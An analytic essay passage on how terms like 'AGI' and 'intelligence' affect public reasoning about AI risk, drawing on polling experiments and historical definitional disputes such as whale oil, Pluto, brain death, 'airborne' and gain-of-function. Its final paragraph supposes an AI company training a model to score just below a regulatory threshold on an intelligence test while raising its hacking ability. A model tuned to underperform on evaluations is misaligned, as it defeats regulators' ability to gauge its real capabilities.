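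Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance once we allow for the number of tests. Whichever headlines people saw, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

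One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range expected by chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

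However, participants in these experiments did not have to choose between risks. Suppose a funder reads about extinction and remains as worried as before about biased software that decides which patients to treat first. If she has money for only one safety project and chooses one meant to prevent an AI takeover, work on the biased software still goes without her funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that reading about extinction makes individuals worry less about existing harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make existing harms less visible.

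The broader claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which such talk does this by increasing hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, the claim would still need evidence that the money reduced work on present harms.

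These experiments used stories about danger, and no participant read an argument over whether AI is really intelligent. A dispute about a word could take up attention without making anyone more worried, so the results may not apply to it.

### What happens with other words

Researchers have studied the wording of climate change for longer. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was real, calling it "global warming" for some and "climate change" for the rest. Among Republicans, 60% said that "climate change" was real, but only 44% said so of "global warming". Among Democrats, the figures were almost identical, at 86% and 87%.

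A plausible reason is that "global warming" had become associated with the other side. The term also suggests that temperatures can only go up, so a cold winter may seem to count against it. Either way, the effect depended on what people had already heard about the term. AI doesn't yet divide Americans this way, so we shouldn't expect the same pattern, but a long partisan fight over "superintelligence" might produce it.

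More alarming terms don't necessarily make people more concerned. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2024) compared several terms in a survey of about 5,000 US residents. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not raise concern more than the familiar terms did. Campaigners who hope to raise concern about AI by replacing "AGI" with a more frightening term may also find that it doesn't work.

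Technical vocabulary can also discourage readers. For *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman and colleagues (2020) had 650 adults read about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Jargon made the passages harder to read and left people feeling less interested in science and less knowledgeable about it. Defining the terms didn't solve the problem. This matters for vocabularies that describe AI by its capabilities, since "50% time horizon" and "instrumental convergence" are more precise than "intelligence" but mean nothing to most people. The question "How often can it break into a well-defended browser?" is just as precise and much easier to follow.

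Redefining a familiar word avoids the jargon, but people tend to fall back on the old meaning. Eugen Fischer and Paul Engelhardt have studied how this happens with words that have one dominant sense. "See", for example, usually means seeing with the eyes, which suggests that the thing seen is in front of the viewer, but in "I see your point" it means only "understand". In *Lingering Stereotypes* (2020), they combined ratings of how plausible sentences were with measurements of people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. They found that competent speakers automatically drew inferences that fit the dominant sense even when the context called for the other one and the speakers knew the inferences were inappropriate.

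"Intelligent" could easily work the same way. Its dominant sense comes from people, and intelligent people generally also have feelings, common sense and some idea of right and wrong. That would help explain why Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to be kinder, even though they were using a narrow definition. It would also be a practical reason to share Cappelen's doubts about whether anyone controls what a word means. If a company or regulator defines the word carefully, many readers will follow the definition when they stop to think, but when reading quickly they may draw conclusions from the old meaning without noticing.

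### Five polls and one direction

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in all of them. Each survey had a randomly recruited sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 US adults, and the polling organisations used different questions and answer options. If wording had a strong effect on general attitudes, the surveys should have produced different results on whether people like AI.

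The wording did affect the numbers. In a Pew survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% took a middle option. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good and 55% harm. A newspaper could therefore report that either a tenth or a third of Americans have a positive view of AI. It would be harder to find a fair question that most people answered positively. Wording also affected the survey of AI researchers, whose forecasts for "tasks" and "labour" were decades apart, but in both public polls negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

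Pew has also changed its wording. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn to do things people typically do, such as recognising speech. About twice as many people were concerned as excited that year, and more than five times as many in 2026. Some of this shift in opinion could come from dropping "computer programs", since Langer and colleagues found that the phrase sounds more controllable than "artificial intelligence".

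Wording is unlikely to account for most of the variation in public attitudes toward AI. Attitudes have moved sharply within a single year. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten Americans told the Bentley-Gallup survey in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, according to Gallup (2026). The technology was usually called "AI" throughout, so the name probably did not cause either shift.

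The polls are less informative about risk. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems right, but the answers don't show how large they think it is. Someone could be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. People may also be very concerned about extinction and still think, like Hoes and Gilardi's participants, that AI is more likely to cause other harms.

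Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% agreed. Most of the experiments on AI described above recruited people through Prolific, a website where anyone can volunteer for studies. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between people who read different wordings. But the participants' average trust or worry may differ from the public's by more than any of the wordings changed it.

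### From a label to a fight

A label seems to matter most when people have little other information about a system. Chris's story gave readers the system's task and name but not its track record, and the name affected trust more for one task than for the other. Langer and colleagues expect labels to matter less when people also learn how accurate a system is, though they didn't test this. General attitudes have changed much more in response to what people read and experience than to humanlike wording. The evidence is most limited on judgments of risk, because few of these researchers asked people how likely a particular harm was, and none asked what they would pay to prevent it.

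None of these studies shows how a public dispute over a word affects people. Participants read one wording, usually alone and for a few minutes, and nobody told them that experts disagreed about it. People who followed the news about Astra in September 2026 heard experts and executives contradict one another. Such a dispute could affect people's judgment even if the word itself has no effect on them. They might conclude that the experts don't know what they are talking about and ignore both the warnings and the boasts. They might lose patience before the discussion turns to web browsers. Or they might notice, as Johnson did with "economically valuable work", that a definition contains an assumption they don't share.

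Researchers could test whether debates about what counts as AGI make audiences worse at judging danger. They would record two debates of the same length with the same speakers, one about whether an AI system called Astra is AGI and the other about whether it could shut down a hospital's network. Half of each audience would then learn that Astra had done well on a hacking test, and the other half that it had done badly. Everyone would estimate the chance of an attack and say whether the hospital should pay for a monitor. The researchers would compare how far the hacking result changed each audience's estimates, rather than which debate frightened people more, since people might have been too frightened or too calm to begin with. If the result made less difference to those who had watched the AGI debate, that debate would have made them worse at judging the danger.

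## What happened when other contested words were revised

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether redefining "intelligence" changes how the public reasons about AI risk. But people have often argued over what other words mean when something practical depended on the answer. The disputes over "fish", "planet", "death", "airborne" and "gain of function" have gone on long enough to show what revising a definition can and can't achieve.

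### Whether whale oil was fish oil

To protect the public from contaminated oil, New York law in 1818 required all fish oil sold there to be inspected, and anyone who avoided inspection owed $25 a barrel, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. The inspector, James Maurice, sued him for the $75, and Judd argued in his defense that whales are not fish.

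Judd's main witness was the naturalist Samuel Mitchill, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". Maurice's lawyers did not dispute the anatomy but argued that a court should interpret the law by "common and popular usage", as Lateral's *When whales were fish* recounts. A leather dealer testified that he called every kind of marine oil "fish oil". Another witness had known of frauds in whale oil and thought inspection would end them. This testimony was more relevant to the law's purpose than Mitchill's.

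The lawyers also attacked the idea that naturalists should decide how animals are classified. According to Ritvo's *All the Fish of the Sea*, experts agreed that whales were mammals but often disagreed about which features should count most in classifying animals, and Maurice's lawyer William Sampson used this disagreement against Mitchill. In *Cutting the World at Its Joints*, an interview by Najafi (2008), the historian D. Graham Burnett describes a lawyer asking what would stop naturalists from bringing in an orangutan and saying that it should vote. Burnett takes the remark as a thinly veiled reference to New York's debate at the time over whether free black men should vote. People cared who had the authority to classify animals partly because the same experts might also classify humans.

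According to *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020), the judge, Richard Riker, told the jury to find for Judd if they thought either that whales were not fish or that whale oil was not fish oil. After 15 minutes, the jury found for Maurice.

Phillips argues in *Cetacean semantics* that the jury only had to decide what the legislature had meant by "fish oil", not what whales are. The jury may still have got that wrong, because the law mainly affected merchants, who never sold whale oil as fish oil. One merchant said the two were as different as molasses and sugar.

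The legislature soon passed a new law that limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker had put off deciding whether Judd should have a new trial, and he now refused one. He reasoned that if legislators had needed to change the law to exclude whale oil, the old law must have covered it. Judd still had to pay, and Maurice resigned because his job was no longer worth much.

The new law named the oil that inspectors should check, without saying whether a whale is a fish. This made the law much clearer, but not necessarily better. *Whales on trial* (David Marcus, 2018) reports that whale-oil merchants lobbied for the exemption, while the leather tanners who bought the oil had wanted inspections. If the witness was right about fraud, the tanners lost some protection.

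Chalmers illustrates verbal disputes with the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who calls the whale a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. Burnett found that real whalers in the 1820s and 1830s generally kept the word "whale" for species they could sell. Blue whales were too big and fast to kill, so a whaler might write that he had seen plenty of them "but no whales". This usage made sense for people hunting for a living, much as the profit-based definition of AGI suited OpenAI's investors, but it would have been little use to a sailor who wanted to know which animals might sink his boat.

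### Voting on the planets

In 2005 astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves names for objects in the sky, had a procedure for naming asteroids and comets but none for naming a new planet. Its leaders concluded that they couldn't name Eris until they decided whether it was a planet. *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021), which opposes the definition the IAU chose, calls this a grave error. It argues that the IAU should have changed the naming procedure instead, and points out that zoologists name animals under rules that leave their classification open.

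The IAU's rules required it to publish scientific proposals months before a vote. Its leaders expected heavy pressure from the media, so they kept the proposed definition of "planet" secret until members had gathered in Prague in August 2006. The proposal angered astronomers who study orbits, because it left out whether a planet dominates its orbit. They led a group that wrote an alternative in about four days, and it passed on the last day of the meeting, when only a little over 400 members were still there to vote.

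Under the definition announced by the IAU (2006), a planet must:

- orbit the Sun
- have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round
- have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto fails the last test because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. It became a "dwarf planet", which under the IAU's rules is not a kind of planet.

Nobody counted the votes on the definition of "planet", though the IAU reported "a great majority". The often-quoted figures, 237 in favour and 157 against, come from a separate resolution that made Pluto the model for a new class of objects. Metzger and colleagues cite witnesses who remembered the vote on the definition as about two to one, and another who thought it was almost tied. He may have been thinking of the vote on a proposed name for the new class, which failed by 183 votes to 186.

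Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against the definition (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*). Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, complained in *Pluto Demoted* that fewer than 5% of the world's astronomers had voted. He also objects that the definition depends on an object's location, or "ZIP code". A more distant orbit is longer and takes more mass to clear, so the Earth would stop being a planet if it were far enough from the Sun. Stern would count anything massive enough to be round but not massive enough to ignite as a star, which would give the solar system more than 100 planets, including the Moon.

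Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, thinks a poor classification leads scientists to ask the wrong questions. He told Pearson that nobody discussed Stern's definition until Pluto lost its status, and in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* (2026) he attributes the wish to reverse the decision more to nostalgia than to science. He may be right about the motive, but it doesn't affect whether Stern's objection is sound.

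The definition also has a practical fault that people who write tests for AGI would recognise. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) criticises it for leaving out planets around other stars and not properly explaining what clearing a neighbourhood means. Extending it to those planets would be difficult because astronomers can't yet detect small objects near them, and so can't tell whether the planets have cleared their orbits.

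Twenty years after ruling that Pluto is not a planet, the IAU shows no sign of reopening the question, and many planetary scientists ignore the ruling. In Cooper's *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (2026), the planetary astronomer Paul Byrne says that Pluto and the other dwarf planets are all planets, but adds that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto." Rudolph observes that someone can say "I don't accept the IAU's definition!" even if they know all about Pluto and the ruling.

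Very little except the naming of Eris had to wait for the vote. In October 2006 the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) assured teachers that a spacecraft would still visit Pluto in 2015, and it did. The argument can still take attention from matters that need it more. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to "Make Pluto a Planet Again". Wong (2026), in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, notes that he was there to defend a budget that would cut NASA's science spending by 46%. A cut that large could determine how much anyone learns about Pluto, whether or not it is called a planet.

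### Two ways to be dead

Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña distinguish words that we use tolerantly from words that we use strictly. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties, although botanists class them as fruit. Few people find this troubling, because we use "fruit" tolerantly and both uses are legitimate. We use "dead" strictly. Doctors used to pronounce some people dead who would have revived, and they were wrong even by their own standard, because they had always meant something irreversible. On this view, a new test for death is a better way of detecting the same thing.

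By the 1960s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart and lungs going after the brain had permanently stopped working. Doctors could agree about everything happening in such a patient's body and still disagree about whether the patient was alive. They needed an answer to know whether they could switch off the ventilator. Surgeons needed one too, because they had begun transplanting human hearts in December 1967 and had to know whether removing the heart would be killing the donor.

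A committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, published a report in August 1968 whose stated purpose was "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death". The patient had to be unresponsive, with no movement, reflexes or unaided breathing. Doctors had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce similar signs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the result.

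The committee said openly that patients who would never wake were a burden to their families and to hospitals short of beds, and that outdated criteria for death could cause controversy over transplants. Haslanger would approve of stating what a concept is for before defining it. But stating these reasons also allowed critics to say that the committee had redefined death to obtain organs.

Beecher's committee had no legal authority and thought it needed none, because the law let doctors determine whether someone was dead. Hospitals began using the new criterion before most legislatures had considered it. Kansas passed the first state law recognising it in 1970, and other states followed with different wording, so the same person could in principle be legally dead in one state but not in another.

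In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, for every state to adopt. It says a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing, or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must decide by "accepted medical standards", which lets them improve their tests without a change in the law. Most states adopted the act or something close to it, and all now recognise brain death in some form.

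The two criteria worked well for about a generation, but the wording of the second doesn't quite match what doctors test. In some patients who meet the accepted tests for brain death, a small part of the brain still releases a hormone that controls the body's water balance. These patients have not lost all functions of the brain, as the act literally requires. Some families have also rejected the idea of brain death. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead after surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious objection to brain death. California had issued a death certificate, but in New Jersey she remained legally alive until her heart stopped in 2018.

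The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee in 2021 to revise the act. Its members disagreed about whether the hormone should matter, whether families could refuse the tests, and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A heart has stopped permanently if nobody is going to restart it, but irreversibly only if nobody could. Surgeons who take organs soon after a heart stops usually know only that nobody will restart it. The commission paused the work in September 2023 without agreement. The following month, several medical societies issued a guideline that let doctors declare brain death even if the brain was still releasing the hormone.

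Hospitals could therefore carry on, although the law and the guideline still differed. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña's view explains why it was a mistake to bury people who could have revived. It explains the later disputes less well, because further research on the hormone won't settle whether a patient who still produces it should count as dead.

### What "airborne" meant

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public on social media that it was a "FACT" that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Most people would have taken this to mean that they couldn't catch the disease by breathing the air in a room. Specialists in infection control used the word more narrowly. They called the particles people breathe or cough out "droplets" if they were wider than 5 micrometres, and these were supposed to fall to the ground within a metre or so. A disease was airborne only if, like measles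 or tuberculosis, it spread through smaller particles, which float farther. WHO thought COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets.

The dividing line was in the wrong place. In still air, a droplet 5 micrometres wide takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Doubling the width cuts the time to roughly a quarter, so a droplet 10 micrometres wide still takes about eight minutes. One 100 micrometres wide takes about five seconds, which is closer to what the specialists had in mind. Many of the particles they called droplets could therefore drift around a room long enough for someone else to inhale them.

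The argument was partly verbal, since WHO could deny that the disease was airborne in WHO's sense of the word while accepting that people standing close together might inhale the virus. But if both sides had stopped using the word, as Chalmers suggests, they would still have disagreed about whether someone could catch COVID-19 from across a badly ventilated room. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal to recognise that risk. Within days WHO said it could not rule out this kind of spread in crowded, poorly ventilated places. Its public advice did not plainly use the word "airborne" until December 2021.

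The word "airborne" mattered because of the precautions attached to it. Hospitals normally handle an airborne disease with special isolation rooms and close-fitting respirators, which were scarce in early 2020. Officials may have been reluctant to use the word because it would have required equipment they didn't have. For everyone else, washing hands and standing a metre apart make sense if a disease spreads by droplets, but if it spreads through the air, there is more reason to open windows and wear masks indoors.

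The timing of WHO's advice suggests that its position delayed some of those measures. WHO did not recommend masks for the general public until June 2020, and it published its detailed guide to ventilation in March 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist for most of the pandemic, said when she left in 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. This is good evidence that the advice was late, but it does not show how many people fell ill as a result. Doubts about cloth masks and the need to save medical masks for hospitals also delayed the advice on masks, and governments could act without waiting for WHO.

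Japan did act without waiting. On 9 March 2020, nearly three weeks before WHO's post, its expert panel warned the public about places that were poorly ventilated, crowded and full of people talking at close range. Investigators had noticed that outbreaks tended to begin there. The advice became known as avoiding the "three Cs" (closed spaces, crowded places and close contact), and people could follow it without knowing the size of a droplet. Japan had fewer deaths in the first year than most rich countries, but there are too many other possible reasons to credit the slogan with much of that.

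In April 2024 WHO and public health agencies from several parts of the world published new terms for how respiratory infections spread. Infected people give off particles of any size, now called "infectious respiratory particles". These spread disease "through the air" when someone inhales them, which is airborne transmission, or when they land directly on someone's mouth, nose or eyes. The new terms drop the 5-micrometre size cut-off and the fixed distance.

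The agencies also said that calling a disease airborne should not automatically require the full set of hospital precautions. This may be the most useful part of the revision, because officials have a reason to avoid an accurate word if using it commits hospitals to expensive equipment. Now they can describe how a disease spreads and decide separately how to respond. The agencies still had to work out that response, and the revision came four years after the post.

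### The many meanings of "gain of function"

In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much harmless laboratory work involves such changes, as does some of the work behind vaccines. In public debate, "gain-of-function research" usually means making a dangerous virus more dangerous. The definition the US government adopts affects which experiments it funds and which need a special review.

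In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments. It used the phrase "gain of function" but didn't rely on it to define the scope of the pause, which covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Officials then asked advisers to develop a lasting policy. Some researchers complained that the pause had stopped useful work, and the government later let several projects resume.

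In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with reviews of work on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens made more transmissible or more harmful that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness. The new term was much closer to what people feared, but the dispute shifted to other words. Work needed a review only if researchers could "reasonably" anticipate that it would produce such a pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not explained what standard "reasonably" set. By then the department had reviewed only a handful of projects.

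Meanwhile, the old phrase had become the subject of a bitter public dispute. At a Senate hearing in May 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of funding gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, flatly denied it. Fauci was using the narrow official criteria, and Paul a broader meaning. Three years later, a House subcommittee asked the NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, much the same question. He said it depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense the answer was yes.

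People who saw the first exchange could easily conclude that one of the two men was lying about what had happened in a laboratory. They learned little about how risky the experiments were or how well they were supervised, which they needed to know whichever definition was right. Settling the definition also would not have shown where the pandemic came from.

The government tried again in May 2024 with a policy on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", which covered more work than the 2017 reviews had and was due to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that brought back the older phrase as "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order defined this by seven kinds of outcome, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it to resist treatment, and limited it to work that "could result in significant societal consequences".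 It suspended federal funding for such work until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write one, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

The words "could result in" leave nearly as much room for argument as "could lead to" does in the proposed ban on superintelligence. A microbiologist who wants to know whether an experiment is allowed has to guess how an official will read them. But both pauses took effect before experts had agreed on a definition. If the research was as dangerous as its critics feared, a rough description that applied at once was better than a precise one three years later. Otherwise, the rough description needlessly stopped useful work.

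### Comparing the remedies

| Word | Who could change it | What they did | Did action wait for a definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | The state legislature, for its own law | Named the oil that needed inspection | No |
| Planet | The IAU, for official classifications | Voted on a definition and created "dwarf planet" | Yes, the naming of Eris did |
| Death | Legislatures and courts, guided by doctors | Accepted two criteria and left the tests to doctors | No, hospitals moved before most laws |
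| Airborne | WHO, for its own advice | Replaced the cut-off at 5 micrometres with new terms | Partly, as WHO's advice on masks and ventilation came late |
| Gain of function | The US government, for research it funds | Paused funding, then tried narrower and broader terms | No |

Rules that avoided the contested word generally worked fastest. New York's legislators could write "fish liver oil" because they knew which oil they wanted to inspect, and Japan's experts could describe risky places because they had traced outbreaks to them. Neither group had to settle what counted as a fish or a droplet, but both had to know roughly where the danger lay. Such a rule can also leave something out, and debate over the word won't reveal the omission because the rule doesn't use the word.

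Splitting the term worked best when people had two good uses for it and couldn't give up either. Doctors still needed to pronounce someone dead when the heart stopped, and they also needed a way to decide whether patients on ventilators were dead. The two criteria for death met both needs. They worked less well for families who believed that there was only one kind of death and that it hadn't happened yet. Splitting is easier with a word such as "fruit", whose botanical and culinary meanings can differ without distressing anyone.

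New terms took longest and had the most mixed results. "Infectious respiratory particles" improved on the old vocabulary because scientists had found a specific mistake in it. "Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" was more precise than "gain of function", but most people had never heard of it, so politicians kept using the old phrase and eventually put it back into policy. "Dwarf planet" was arguably the least successful. It contains the word it was meant to replace, and it settled a question that few astronomers needed to answer for their work.

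Some of these results depended on how much people tried to settle. The legislators decided what one law covered without trying to change zoology, whereas the IAU tried to define what a planet is. Metzger and colleagues point out that biologists have argued about the meaning of "species" since at least the 1700s, and think the argument has helped biology progress. Scientists can evidently work for centuries without agreeing on a central term, as long as no urgent decision depends on it.

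### Where "intelligence" is different

Each of these words had a body that could change it for some official purpose, but no body has that authority over "intelligence". A legislature can define "superintelligence" for one law, and two companies can define "AGI" for one contract, but nobody can announce a definition that laboratories, regulators and newspapers would all be expected to follow. The AGI Society can compare tests but can't make anyone accept one.

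Such a body might not help. WHO's authority helped spread its mistake, since people around the world had good reason to believe what it called a fact. AI has no equivalent, so no single organisation can wrongly assure everyone that the machines aren't intelligent and therefore can't hurt them. But when a company or a critic says something like that, nobody has the standing to correct it. Even if somebody did, many people might ignore the correction, as the head of NASA ignores the IAU.

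The facts are also less settled for AI. Everyone at Judd's trial could agree that whales breathe air, and astronomers agreed about where Pluto was, but people who argue about whether a model is intelligent often also disagree about what it can do. The dispute over "airborne" is the closest comparison in this respect, because it mixed a question about a word with a question about how people catch a disease. Physicists could correct the droplet rule by calculating how fast particles fall. Testers can similarly measure a particular ability, such as breaking into a browser, but such measurements would not establish where intelligence begins.

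AI is also changing much faster than any of these subjects. Pluto has changed little since 2006, so a committee could take four years to classify it without falling behind. The best AI agents went from failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to completing a large share of them in little more than a year. If experts took as long to revise "intelligence" as WHO and its partners took to revise "airborne", they would be describing systems that most people had stopped using.

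Finally, AI developers can change the thing being defined. Whale-oil merchants could lobby the legislature but had no way to change whales. A virologist can redesign an experiment to fall outside a definition, and an AI company has much more freedom to make such changes. If a law took effect at a certain score on a test of general intelligence, the company could train a model to score just below it while improving the model's ability to hack. If investors would pay more for "AGI", the company could instead train the model to score well.
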